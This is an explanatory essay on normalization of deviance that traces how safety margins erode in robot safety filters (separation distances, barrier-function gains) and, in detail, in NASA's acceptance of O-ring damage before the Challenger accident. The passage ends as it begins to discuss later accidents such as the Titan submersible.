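# Normalization of deviance and the gradual loss of safety margins, from the space shuttle to robot fleets

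## Safety margins and the filters that enforce them in robots

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization comes to accept departures from a safety standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after years of flights with damaged seals in the booster rockets. Researchers have since applied it to accidents in many other fields. The concept also applies to any machine whose safety depends on a limit that people can adjust, including robots that work near people. A few numbers in these robots' software set how fast they may move and how close to a person they may come.

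### Margins, factors and deviance

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions a system normally meets and those at which it would cause harm. If a road bridge would collapse under 60 tonnes and the heaviest ordinary traffic puts 20 tonnes on it, the margin is 40 tonnes. Engineers more often express the margin as a ratio, the safety factor, which is strength divided by load, or 3 for this bridge. The margin is meant to cover whatever the designer could not list in advance, such as an overloaded lorry or rust that an inspector overlooked.

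"Safety factor" can also mean the ratio that a law, a building code or the owner's own policy requires, as opposed to the ratio a bridge actually has. If the owner's policy requires 3 and the national code requires 2, the bridge can fall below the first while still meeting the second. This happens when lorries get heavier over the years, raising the ordinary load to 24 tonnes and lowering the actual factor to 2.5. The bridge looks the same and every lorry still gets across, but the owner is now violating its own policy without breaking the law.

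That is deviance in Vaughan's sense, a departure from the standard an organization has set for itself. It need not break a rule, and it is often documented. The owner's chief engineer may sign a waiver, which formally permits operation without meeting a safety requirement. The baseline is the approved standard against which reviewers judge a new deviation, and it moves too if next year's reviewers then compare the load with 2.5 instead of 3.

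### A planner above, a filter below

Much of a robot's safety margin is in software, usually in a layer separate from the one that decides what the robot should do.

A robot's planner is the software that decides what the robot should do next. In general-purpose robots it is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Such planners are hard to verify. A safety filter is a simpler layer beneath the planner that checks each command against fixed limits and alters or stops any command that would break one. Verification methods have historically trailed new control methods by years or decades, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial that presents filtering as a way to use the new controllers sooner.

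Suppose the planner commands the arm to swing left at one metre per second. The filter predicts the result from that command, the arm's current position and speed, and the latest sensor reading of where people are. If the result stays within the limits, the filter sends the command to the motors unchanged. If it doesn't, but the same swing at half the speed would, the filter can send that instead. If no command close to the original would stay within them, the robot brakes.

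*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback behaviour that keeps the robot safe, and a scheme for intervening when the monitor flags a problem. Designs differ mostly in how they intervene. Some switch to a backup controller, while others gradually adjust the planner's command as the robot approaches the limit. With vision-language-action planners, the filter typically runs at every time step, before the robot executes the command, as in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026). The same paper notes that a correction can push the robot into situations unlike the demonstrations its planner learned from. An intervention can therefore do more harm than a delay of a second or two.

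The protection holds only if the robot starts from a safe state and the filter rejects every command that fails the check. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the filter needs fresh estimates of the robot's surroundings with justified error bounds, corrective actions the robot can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. Some newer filters are learned. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a neural network estimates whether an action satisfies a constraint written in plain language, and control switches to a safer learned behaviour if it does not. Because the limit in such a design is an estimate, it is harder to state exactly how much margin there is. The two filters below are easier to examine because their margins are explicit numbers.

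### Separation monitoring

Many factory robots that share floor space with workers use speed and separation monitoring. A scanner or camera measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops when that distance falls below the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines this threshold as the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before colliding with a person, and says it should be as short as possible to avoid needless braking.

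The 2011 edition of the factory-robot standard ISO 10218-2 already listed the method, but without details of how to implement it, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Fuller guidance followed in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification numbered ISO/TS 15066. Most of its requirements passed into the next edition of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), where the separation distance has a binding annex of its own. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula from the 2016 specification:

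Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective distance. Sh is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops, Sr is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and Ss is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If no sensor measures the person's speed, the usual assumption is that they walk straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives 2.0 metres per second for separations under half a metre. For example, suppose an arm moving towards the person at 1.0 metre per second needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, covers 0.15 metres while stopping, and has combined allowances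 of 0.3 metres. The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres, and the robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before braking. The total separation needed is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 metres.

The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to a commercial arm, the UR10e, moving at 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. The result is 0.236 metres before allowances for the person-detecting sensor. But an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, five times the stopping distance entered. Correcting that input nearly doubles the result, to 0.436 metres.

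Suppose someone shortens the 1.19 metres to 0.90 and changes nothing else. The table compares the worst case with an ordinary approach, in which a person strolls towards the arm at 0.8 metres per second and the sensor is off by 5 centimetres.

| | Worst case | Ordinary approach |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
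| Intrusion and sensor error | 0.30 m | 0.05 m |
| Distance used up | 1.19 m | 0.62 m |
| Left over with a 1.19 m limit | 0 | 0.57 m |
| Left over with a 0.90 m limit | −0.29 m | 0.28 m |

When a person approaches in the usual way, the robot stops with room to spare under either limit, so the only change people notice is that it halts less often. The missing 0.29 metres matters only when, at the same time, the person is walking fast, the robot is moving toward them and the sensor error is large. The arm then reaches the person about a quarter of a second after detection, still moving at roughly half a metre per second.

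Measurements from real workplaces also show safety margins that look unused. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) used cameras to map where people stood at two working robot cells over several shifts. Operators kept to a small area in front of the workpiece holder and rarely entered large parts of the protective zone. The researchers proposed shortening the protective distance for one cell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, about the same cut as in the table. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average over the test period.

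Bajrami and colleagues made a different kind of cut, though. They calculated the speed that each candidate zone would permit under the separation requirement, and left the decision to the safety engineer. The arm in the example could also run safely with a 0.90 metre limit if it slowed from 1.0 to about 0.65 metres per second. A person looking at the painted line on the floor could not tell which kind of cut had been made.

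### Control barrier functions

The simplest form of separation monitoring stops the robot when the separation falls below a threshold. A control barrier function instead slows the robot progressively as it nears a limit. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) set out this approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Researchers now also place such filters beneath vision-language-action planners, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes.

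Let h be the distance left before the robot reaches its limit, so that h is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit itself. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimization problem. Among all the commands the robot could execute, it picks the one nearest to the planner's command for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the remaining distance changes, and α is a positive number that an engineer chooses. The condition caps the speed of approach at α times the distance left. With α at 2 per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second when half a metre is left, at 0.2 metres per second when 10 centimetres are left, and not at all when no distance is left. If the condition always holds, h shrinks no faster than an exponential decay and never falls below zero. When the planner's command satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

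Raising α lets the robot brake later. The arm from the earlier example, moving towards the limit at 1.0 metre per second, begins to slow half a metre away if α is 2 and 12.5 centimetres away if α is 8. It needs 15 centimetres to stop, so in the second case it overruns the limit even under full braking. The inequality is still valid, but the motors cannot brake hard enough to satisfy it. Until α reaches the point where this happens, an observer would notice only that the robot moves faster and has less time to react to a surprise.

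*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) accounts for braking with a different h: the smallest predicted gap between person and robot during a worst-case stop, minus a buffer C. Because h already includes the stop, a gain as high as 9.65 (γ in the paper, α here) could probably work. An automatic search chose this gain and other settings to keep the robot moving quickly with few errors and safety violations.

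The buffer C, which Parma and colleagues set to 0.25 metres, absorbs errors in predicting how the person will move. Shrinking it shifts the point where h equals zero, so the robot comes closer to the person while the values of h look as safe as before. The buffer was needed in a test on a real arm, where they recorded moments when h was below zero and the arm was still moving towards the person because the motors could not reverse it quickly enough. They suggest a larger C as a remedy, but also that better forecasts of human movement could justify a smaller one and raise output.

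This kind of adjustability is a selling point. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) lists a transparent tuning interface as one of the requirements for an industrial filter, and offers a single parameter that sets how aggressively its own filter intervenes.

### The settings, and the two ways to be wrong

Most robots have several such numbers, and loosening any one of them uses up margin.

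- Distance: the protective distance in separation monitoring, or the buffer in a barrier function.
- Speed. If the example arm's top speed rises from 1.0 to 1.2 metres per second with the same brakes, the distance it needs grows from 1.19 to 1.37 metres. Leaving the distance setting alone is then itself a loss of margin.
- Force. Some robots may touch people, within limits on force and pressure. The 2025 standard lists such limits for 29 regions of the body, as Hartmann and colleagues describe.
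- The gain α, which governs how late the robot brakes.
- The delay before a stop. An engineer may have the filter wait for several sensor readings to agree, so that one flicker does not halt the line. For the example arm, each extra tenth of a second costs 0.26 metres.
- The confidence needed to detect a person. Image-based detectors attach a score to each detection, and the filter ignores scores below a threshold. A higher threshold puts an end to halts for a coat on a chair, and may also discard a worker half hidden behind a pallet.

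The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has a new clause on these parameters. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it calls for checksums, verification of the configuration, and protection against unauthorized change. These measures guard against tampering and typing errors, but much less against changes by an authorized engineer with a plausible reason. The main deterrent for that engineer is the renewed risk assessment that any change to an approved cell requires. It does discourage changes. Bajrami and colleagues found companies reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, and could recruit no test customers beyond their first two. But the standard covers only industrial sites that exclude the public, so it does not apply to service robots or household products.

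A filter can make two kinds of error. One is a false stop, an intervention when the planner's command would have done no harm. Bajrami and colleagues describe a common cause, in which the protective zone extends into a walkway and the robot halts for people who are only passing by. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which a filter that keeps a robot from spilling the contents of a bag also keeps it from lifting the bag.

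Too much caution can greatly reduce how much work a robot does. Parma and colleagues ran a robot in simulation for 15,000 seconds beside recorded human movements. It completed 41 laps of its task under a standard separation filter and 789 under their preferred controller. Under a third controller, which let it swerve around the person, the robot completed 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of its target points and swung into the operator's workspace.

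The opposite error, a miss, can occur only when the planner issues a dangerous command, meaning one that would injure someone if nothing stopped it. The miss probability is the chance that the filter, at its current settings, fails to stop such a command. False stops show up in the production figures within a shift, but the miss probability has no visible effect until a dangerous command arrives. The number of false stops a robot makes per dangerous command strongly influences what its operators want to change.

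With the sensors and brakes held fixed, loosening any setting on the list reduces false stops but raises the probability of a miss. Better information can make this tradeoff less severe. Ordinary sensors cannot tell a worker from a driverless cart, so the robot slows for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 metres away in their measurements, and a shorter protective distance for carts. This creates a new way to miss a person, because clothing weakens the heat signal. If the camera mistakes a heavily dressed worker for a cart, the robot will apply the shorter distance to that worker.

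## How damaged seals became acceptable on the space shuttle

The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets expected no heat damage to the rubber seals, but over time engineers raised the amount they would accept. By January 1986, boosters from 14 of the shuttle's 24 flights had come back with burnt or heated seals, and NASA had kept launching. *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the change through memos, review charts and testimony.

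### The joint

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. The rim of one case fitted into a channel on the next, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas in. Putty on the inner side shielded the rubber from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure would push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the first (primary) ring into the gap. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring would seal the joint in the same way. Workers closed some of these joints at the launch site, and engineers called those field joints. A separate joint attached the nozzle.

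The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Thiokol had adapted the joint from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. In the Titan, though, tightly fitting insulation held back most of the gas, and the designers never intended the single O-ring to bear the full pressure. The shuttle's O-rings had to bear it with only putty in front of them. NASA and Thiokol later cited the Titan's record as a reason to trust the shuttle's joint.

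### From a bad test to a waiver, 1977 to 1983

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The case held, but the two sides of the joint bent apart by up to 0.052 inch (1.3 millimetres) at the primary ring, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would squeeze the two sides together. Its engineers doubted that the rotation would cause serious trouble and scheduled no tests to check.

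Engineers at Marshall disagreed strongly. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and recommended a redesign. He drafted two more memos, which a branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to either. Ray also took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one thought NASA was expecting the ring to do more than it was designed to do. When a review committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint in 1980, the booster programme answered that the tests already done or scheduled were sufficient.

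In November 1980, NASA classed the joint as "1R" in its list of critical parts, a category for redundant parts whose combined failure could kill the crew. In the same entry, NASA recorded that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would still seal once pressure passed 40% of its maximum.

The first damage occurred on the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981. Hot gas eroded a primary ring in the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty, which could focus a jet of gas on one spot, and began testing ways of applying the putty. But nobody raised the damage at the readiness review for the next flight, Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and no recorded argument justified changing the baseline from no erosion to some erosion.

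New tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring stopped working once the joint rotated. In December they reclassified the joint from 1R to 1, meaning that one failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required such a system to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. A headquarters official signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. The justification for the waiver was based on the Titan's history, the leak and pressure tests, and motor firings on the ground.

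The waiver formally accepted a joint with one working seal, but many managers went on counting two. NASA had obtained the waiver because the backup seal was unreliable, yet its reviewers then cited that seal as a reason to fly. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme at the time, told the commission that he had approved the waiver believing the secondary ring would work except when unlucky manufacturing tolerances added up. Problem reports also kept the old label. *The Silent Safety Program*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, notes that Marshall's tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident.

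### A margin of five thousandths of an inch

After flight 41-B in February 1984, engineers found erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and reviewers set a numerical limit on the erosion they would accept. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had held against 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall concluded in its report that the erosion was not a constraint on future launches, and in March headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur.

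The two numbers differ by 0.005 inch, a margin of about 5.5%. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, had already complained that Thiokol had supplied no data to justify its confidence in a damaged ring. NASA's deputy administrator ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and a final answer in August 1985, and the shuttle flew eight times in between.

Managers later described a much larger margin. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that the rings had a safety factor of about two and a half. He divided 0.125 inch, the deepest cut with which a ring had sealed in another test, by the 0.053 inch of erosion seen on STS-2. Most of the apparent improvement came from using the worst erosion observed instead of the worst predicted. The 1984 reviews had used the predicted figure, which gives a factor of only 1.4 even with the 0.125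 inch test result.

### How the leak test fed the damage

After workers closed a joint, they pumped air into the space between the two rings to check that both sealed. At low pressure, the putty could hold back the air by itself and hide a bad primary ring. Thiokol and NASA therefore raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200, so that air leaking past a faulty ring would burst through the putty and reveal the fault. But the air left holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes directed hot gas onto the rubber.

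The commission's list of flights gives this record for the nozzle joints:

| Leak-test pressure (pounds per square inch) | Flights | Flights with nozzle-ring damage or heating | Commission's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 1 | 12% |
| 100 | 8 | 5 | 56% |
| 200 | 8 | 7 | 88% |

Five flights out of eight is 62%, not 56%, and one of the first eight flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them. Neither correction changes the trend, which is weaker in the field joints. Only one of the first nine flights had field-joint damage. The commission wrote that more than half of the flights after the change to 200 pounds had such damage, but its own list shows six out of fifteen.

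The leak test may not have been the only cause of the erosion. The commission points out that in the same period NASA changed the brand of putty and the way workers applied it, stopped inspecting O-rings at the launch site, reused more of the cases and brought in a new assembly contractor. Still, the engineers involved believed that the test made holes and that the holes caused erosion. Thiokol's Brian Russell and NASA's Mulloy both said so under questioning.

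They continued because a lower-pressure test might let a ring fly that could not seal at all. A little erosion seemed acceptable in exchange for knowing that the rings were seated. That trade was sensible for a joint with two good seals, but less so for a field joint, which NASA had officially classed as having one. Not everyone who approved flights knew about the trade. In July 1985 Jesse Moore, the head of shuttle flight at headquarters, heard that raising the nozzle test to 200 pounds would minimize or eliminate erosion. Four nozzle joints had already flown after a test at that pressure, and all four had eroded.

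### Cold weather and a seal that failed, 1985

Flight 51-C lifted off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest shuttle launch up to then. Soot had blown past the primary ring in field joints on both boosters, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, found the grease between the rings jet black over more than 100 degrees of the circumference. The ring had been slow to seal, and gas had worn it away before the seal formed, which was a different fault from erosion by a jet of gas.

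In its February analysis, Thiokol named cold as a factor for the first time. It also called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable", on the grounds that the damage was consistent with earlier experience. The briefing at Marshall was 18 pages long, but headquarters received only one chart, which listed limited exposure and redundancy and left out temperature. In bench tests that spring, Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

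The damage was worse on flight 51-B, which flew in April. When Thiokol took the left nozzle joint apart in June, it found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inch. In February, Thiokol had predicted maximum erosion of 0.070 inch for the primary ring and 0.004 inch for the secondary ring.

Mulloy responded in July by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for all six flights before Challenger's last. The reasoning was that the ring must have been faulty from the start, that the leak test had missed it because that joint was tested at only 100 pounds per square inch, and that testing at 200 would catch any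 other faulty ring.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why the field joint model was not also in doubt when the nozzle joint model had failed so badly. Mulloy replied that field joints already had the stronger leak test. That test made the particular fault less likely in field joints, but it did not show that erosion there could not exceed 0.090 inch. The commission calculated that if a field joint exceeded its prediction by the same ratio as the nozzle joint, the erosion would be 0.225 inch, far deeper than the cut in any ring that had sealed in the tests.

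By now some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Boisjoly wrote to the vice president of engineering on 31 July that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. Thiokol set up a task force, whose members soon complained of delays. One of them, Robert Ebeling, began an October report with "HELP!" A briefing for headquarters in August had listed every case of damage and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical concern, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

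In December, Marshall's director of engineering wanted problems that had been open for six months or more to be closed. So Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although the task force was still looking for a fix. When the commission asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, and Mulloy later called this a clerical error. As a result, the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

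### The launch at 31°F

On 27 January, forecasters predicted that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall well below freezing overnight. In a teleconference, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, collects the participants' testimony about what happened next.

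George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He said NASA might have to wait until April to meet the new rule. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and somebody pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F.

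Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk in private, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. But the ring could lose only 2.4 times the 0.053 inch that had eroded on STS-2.

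Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night its engineers were instead trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

They had better evidence than they realized. The group compared temperatures only among flights with damage and found no pattern, but one appears when the undamaged flights are included. Field-joint rings were damaged or overheated on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Challenger launched the next morning with the joints at about 31°F (−1°C), 22°F colder than on any earlier flight. A field joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The senior officials responsible for the launch had not heard that Thiokol objected.

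### Feynman and the safety factor of three

The physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind these approvals in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. The erosion on flight 51-C had reached a depth of one-third of the ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials said there was a safety factor of three.

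Feynman compared the ring to a bridge designed for a safety factor of three. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor at all, even though it is still standing. The crack means the designer has misunderstood something. The designers had not intended the rings to erode either, so any erosion was evidence of a process nobody had planned for. Without understanding that process, NASA had no basis for ruling out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

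This objection holds even if the measurements were right. A ring with 0.095 inch missing did hold pressure in the laboratory, but a margin also requires a reliable upper limit on the damage, and Feynman showed how weak that limit was. The model behind it was a curve fitted to data from a similar material, in which erosion rose as the 0.58 power of the heat. Some data points were twice as high as the curve, so for that reason alone erosion could plausibly be twice the prediction, or 0.180 inch instead of 0.090. The strength of the gas jet was also unknown, because it depended on the holes in the putty.

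Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

### The turbine blades

Feynman looked at the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, to see whether the boosters were a special case. The standard for the engines had slipped too. No accident had drawn attention to them, so hindsight about a disaster cannot explain the pattern.

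NASA had started from a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies to aircraft engines. An engine can be approved for a given running time only after two sample engines have each run for twice that time without failing. NASA replaced major parts so often that it stopped testing whole engines and applied the rule to components instead. One of these was the high-pressure fuel pump, whose turbine had 59 blades. The blades cracked, which the FAA counts as a failure.

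The earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at that same figure, although half of it, about 690 seconds, would have kept to the spirit of the original rule.

NASA answered objections that it had dropped the factor of two by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that is 1,900 seconds, so NASA considered a limit of 1,375 cautious. Feynman found three faults in this argument. First, NASA had picked the one good sample, when two others that ran as long or longer had 17 cracked blades between them. Second, it no longer required blades to be tested for twice the permitted time, only for an equal time. Third, 1,375 seconds was when inspectors saw a crack, which could have formed earlier. They had last found the blades sound at 1,100 seconds, and later tests did produce cracks at 1,150.

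Finally, NASA changed the definition of failure to count only blades that broke right through. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Inspectors could look for cracks between flights and replace damaged blades, which turned a safety problem into a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this might be correct, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without a blade breaking. But it was not known whether cracks always grew slowly enough for a blade to last through a mission. A new rule based on crack growth can be sound if engineers have measured that growth. The FAA was considering such a rule, but only for well-tested materials and proven models, and the shuttle's engine had neither.

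### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) identified a five-step cycle through which capable engineers kept approving the seals from flight to flight. The response to flight 41-B shows how the cycle worked.

1. A signal of potential danger appears. Engineers find eroded rings on 41-B.
2. An official act acknowledges the danger. Thiokol files a problem report.
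3. Engineers review the evidence, and compare the predicted 0.090 inch with the tested 0.095.
4. An official act accepts the risk. Reviewers clear flight 41-C with some erosion expected.
5. The shuttle launches. Flight 41-C returned safely in April 1984, with new erosion in a nozzle joint.

At the third step, engineers compared the new damage with the damage they had last accepted at the fourth step. They seldom went back to the original design, under which any erosion was a failure, so small decisions added up to a large change. One manager told Vaughan that there was no going back after accepting the first anomaly (*Targets for Firefighting Safety*, 1997). That first acceptance fits the five steps less well than the later ones, because the STS-2 erosion never came up at the next readiness review.

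Vaughan attributes the cycle to three conditions acting together. In the first, which she calls the *production of culture*, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters gradually came to share the belief that the seals were an acceptable risk. The way information reached them encouraged this belief. Some signals were mixed, because several clean flights would follow a damaged one and make the problem seem solved. Others were weak, such as the cold before flight 51-C, which seemed so unusual for Florida that nobody expected it again. By mid-1985 erosion had become routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted.

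The *culture of production* refers to the pressure of schedules and budgets. NASA had told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself through frequent flights, and engineers knew the schedule mattered. They also had to support every recommendation with hard numbers. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle operational, which made it difficult to stop and run the tests that would have produced those numbers. An engineer who had a bad feeling about a seal but no data therefore had little to present at a review.

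The third condition is *structural secrecy*, which Vaughan defines in *System Effects* as the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people overseeing it. This can happen without anyone concealing information. Senior reviewers depended on the booster group for their facts, and each level condensed what it passed up, as happened to the 18 pages on flight 51-C. After a rule change in 1983, Marshall no longer had to report safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme office in Houston. At headquarters, the commission found one person who spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another who spent a tenth.

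Vaughan concludes from all this that the people involved were conforming. They followed the procedures for reviews and waivers, and believed that doing so kept the shuttle safe. She had begun her research assuming the opposite. *Aerossurance's NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her work by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes her account of picking the three most controversial apparent rule violations to study and discovering that all three complied with NASA's rules.

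An exchange the night before the launch illustrates such compliance. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, protested that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this reading asinine, because so much fuel would barely cool even after several hours in air at 100 below zero. Mulloy was complying with the rule as he read it, but that reading left the temperature of the seals uncovered.

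### Mistake or misconduct

The commission was harsher, concluding that NASA and Thiokol accepted rising risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". It also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The press went further and settled on what Vaughan describes as a story of amorally calculating managers who knew the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule.

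Vaughan's evidence against that story is fairly strong. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch had recommended the earlier flights. All but two participants agreed that the engineering case those engineers presented that night was flawed. Mulloy and his colleagues could have waited for the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F, much warmer, though still below Thiokol's limit. During Thiokol's private discussion, the top decision-maker at Marshall was listing people to call to stop the launch. The rumour that the White House wanted the crew in orbit for a link-up with the president's speech also fails, because NASA allowed no outside calls to a crew in its first 48 hours.

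Vaughan goes too far, however, in writing that NASA's managers abided by every launch decision rule. A written requirement obliged Marshall to tell the programme office in Houston about launch constraints, and the commission found that it had not done so in 1985. The commission also noted that reporting requirements were scattered across many documents and that people disagreed about which applied, so the omission may have been due to confusion, but it still broke the requirement. Mulloy also testified that concern about the O-rings had been reported to the highest level of the reviews for Challenger's flight, but the commission could find no mention of it in those reviews.

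The idea of a shared belief also fits 1982 to 1984, when engineers and managers signed the same conclusions and gave technical reasons for them, better than the years before and after. Earlier, Ray and colleagues at Marshall had called the design unacceptable and got no answer. By the summer of 1985, Boisjoly was warning in writing that people could die. Ebeling believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted to the commission that he had not told the right people. Thiokol's engineers nevertheless kept supporting official recommendations to fly. Vaughan attributes this to the demand for numbers they did not have, but fear of the consequences would have produced the same signatures, and the two are hard to tell apart from the documents.

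Rank mattered a great deal on the night itself. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" holds that some complex systems are bound to fail, did not consider Challenger a normal accident. He thought Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscured how managers simply used their power over engineers. Boisjoly's testimony supports this. He recalled that nobody in the Utah room spoke in favour of launching before the managers took over, and that the managers never polled the engineers. Vaughan says that some engineers did favour the launch, but that the commission called only those who opposed it as witnesses. Both accounts could be true if the supporters kept quiet, and Boisjoly acknowledged that some colleagues later said they would have backed the decision.

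Vaughan's disagreement with Perrow is partly one of emphasis, since she too writes that hierarchical power had a devastating effect on the teleconference. The two explanations also cover different decisions. Normalization explains why NASA was still flying that joint in January 1986, and why Thiokol's engineers had to argue against charts they had once used to justify launches. It does not explain why four managers could overrule the people who knew the seals best. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Slater and Pomeroy, 2024) similarly criticizes accounts that reduce the accident to normalized deviance, and traces how budgets, contracts and filtered reports shaped each decision.

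This testimony does not show that the managers expected to lose the shuttle. By McDonald's account, some behaved badly afterwards, but untruthfulness after an accident is weak evidence of what a person believed before it. It is also hard to blame the accident on bad individuals, because NASA transferred the managers responsible for the flawed decisions or let them retire early, and even so Vaughan found much the same pattern of acceptance before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003.

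## Later accidents, and how well the explanation fits them

Normalization of deviance is now a common diagnosis after a disaster, and it often comes early. Bakhtiari (2023), in *Lessons from the Titan submersible*, applied it to the Titan less than eight weeks after the hull imploded, and about two years before official investigators published their findings. A diagnosis that quick may still be right, but it needs checking. The definition supplies four conditions:

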